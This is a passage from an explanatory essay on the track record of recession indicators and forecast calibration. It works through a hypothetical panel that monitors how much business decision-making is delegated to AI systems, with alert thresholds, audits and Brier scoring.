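This is a fair account of what the components did, but it confirms the main criticism. People used the index to predict the whole economy, but four of its ten components are about manufacturing. A panel of banks and software companies could mislead in the same way if it tracked its own sectors accurately while other sectors moved differently. Zabinska-La Monica's point about timing is weaker, because a forecast can't be proven wrong if its date can always be moved.

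Other well-known signals failed at about the same time. In *How were so many economists wrong on whether we'd have a recession?* (Clifford, 2024), Ryan Boyle of the bank Northern Trust lists several. GDP appeared to shrink for two quarters in 2022, though later revisions made one of them positive. Long-term interest rates fell below short-term ones, as they had before every postwar recession. Firms cut temporary staff but not permanent jobs. In 2024 the Sahm rule, which uses rises in unemployment, gave what Boyle thinks was its first false alarm.

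Some of this evidence was counted twice, because the gap between long- and short-term interest rates is one of the index's ten components. Someone watching in 2023 might therefore have seen more independent confirmation than there was.

Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) cites a longer record that was available at the time, from studies in which nearly half of the downturns that such indexes predicted were false signals. A recession forecast of about 50% would therefore have been easier to defend in December 2022 than an unqualified one. One false alarm doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since three in ten warnings given at 70% probability should turn out to be wrong. The repeated forecasts of 2022 and 2023 don't count as several failures either, because they were mostly about the same recession.

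### A panel on paper

The hypothetical panel below combines these parts. Its designers chose the sectors for documented reasons, such as good digital records and mistakes that do little harm. They had already validated the measure.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Sectors | Online retail, insurance, freight and hotels |
| Measure | Share of payments, refunds and orders that AI selects and that take effect before anyone opens the record |
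| Event to predict | A rise of at least 3 points in the same share outside the panel within 12 months |
| Pooling rule | Average the four sectors' *z* values and divide by 0.69 |
| Alert level | CUSUM above 1 |
| First response | Publish a 30% probability and audit firms outside the panel |
| Second response, if the audit confirms a rise | Publish 77% and pause increases in AI systems' spending limits for six months |

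The 0.69 in the pooling rule is the standard deviation of an average of four *z* values with correlations of 0.3, which is √((1 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 4). If the analysts treated the sectors as independent, they would divide by 0.5 and exaggerate every signal by 38%.

At level 1, the CUSUM gives a false alarm in about 9% of quiet quarters. This is close to the 10% in the base-rate example, so the analysts use that example's probabilities until they have their own record. To check whether the predicted event happened, they audit about 1,800 decisions outside the panel every year, which gives them an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%.

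The two responses differ because their costs differ. Acting makes sense if it costs less than the probability multiplied by the loss it would prevent. At a probability of 30%, a €2 million audit is worthwhile if acting on its result would prevent a loss of at least €6.7 million. A pause costing firms €500 million would have to prevent a loss of nearly €1.7 billion at 30%, but only about €650 million at 77%. Agreeing on the responses beforehand makes it harder for officials to ignore an inconvenient alarm or overreact to a frightening one.

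The first alarm comes after an AI company halves its prices. The *z* values are 1.9 in retail, 1.2 in insurance, 1.6 in freight and 0.8 in hotels. They average 1.375, which gives a pooled value of 1.99 and raises the CUSUM from zero to 1.49. The analysts publish a probability of 30% and send auditors to hospitals, builders and public bodies. The auditors find that delegation is rising there too, so the analysts raise the probability to 77%, and regulators start the pause. Collecting the data took a month and the audit took two, so if the panel leads by nine months, the government has six months left. A year later, delegation outside the panel has risen by 4 points despite the pause. The 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the 77% forecast gets 0.05, compared with 0.90 for a constant forecast of 5%.

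Two years later, with the CUSUM back at zero, retail's *z* value jumps to 4.2 while the others are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The pooled value is 1.67 and the CUSUM reaches 1.17, which triggers the alarm again. The analysts again publish a probability of 30% and begin an audit, as agreed. This time the auditors find no rise outside the panel, and they discover that a large retailer's new software no longer records when staff open an invoice. The probability falls to about 9%, and regulators don't start a pause. The false alarm leads only to an audit and some worrying headlines.

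Using the median of the four sectors instead of the average would have avoided the second alarm, since the median was 0.25. The Conference Board's requirement that weakness be widespread has a similar purpose. Either rule guards against one faulty series, but not against several sectors that move together for a reason unrelated to the rest of the economy. The analysts could run the median alongside the average for a few years instead of changing the rule after one mistake.

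A forecast is also hard to score fairly when the response to it works. If the pause had kept delegation outside the panel from rising, the 77% forecast would have scored 0.59 and looked like a bad mistake. The analysts could instead publish two probabilities before regulators decide, perhaps 77% without a pause and 40% with one, and score only the forecast that matches what regulators did. The other forecast would stay untested unless a comparable country received the same warning and chose differently.
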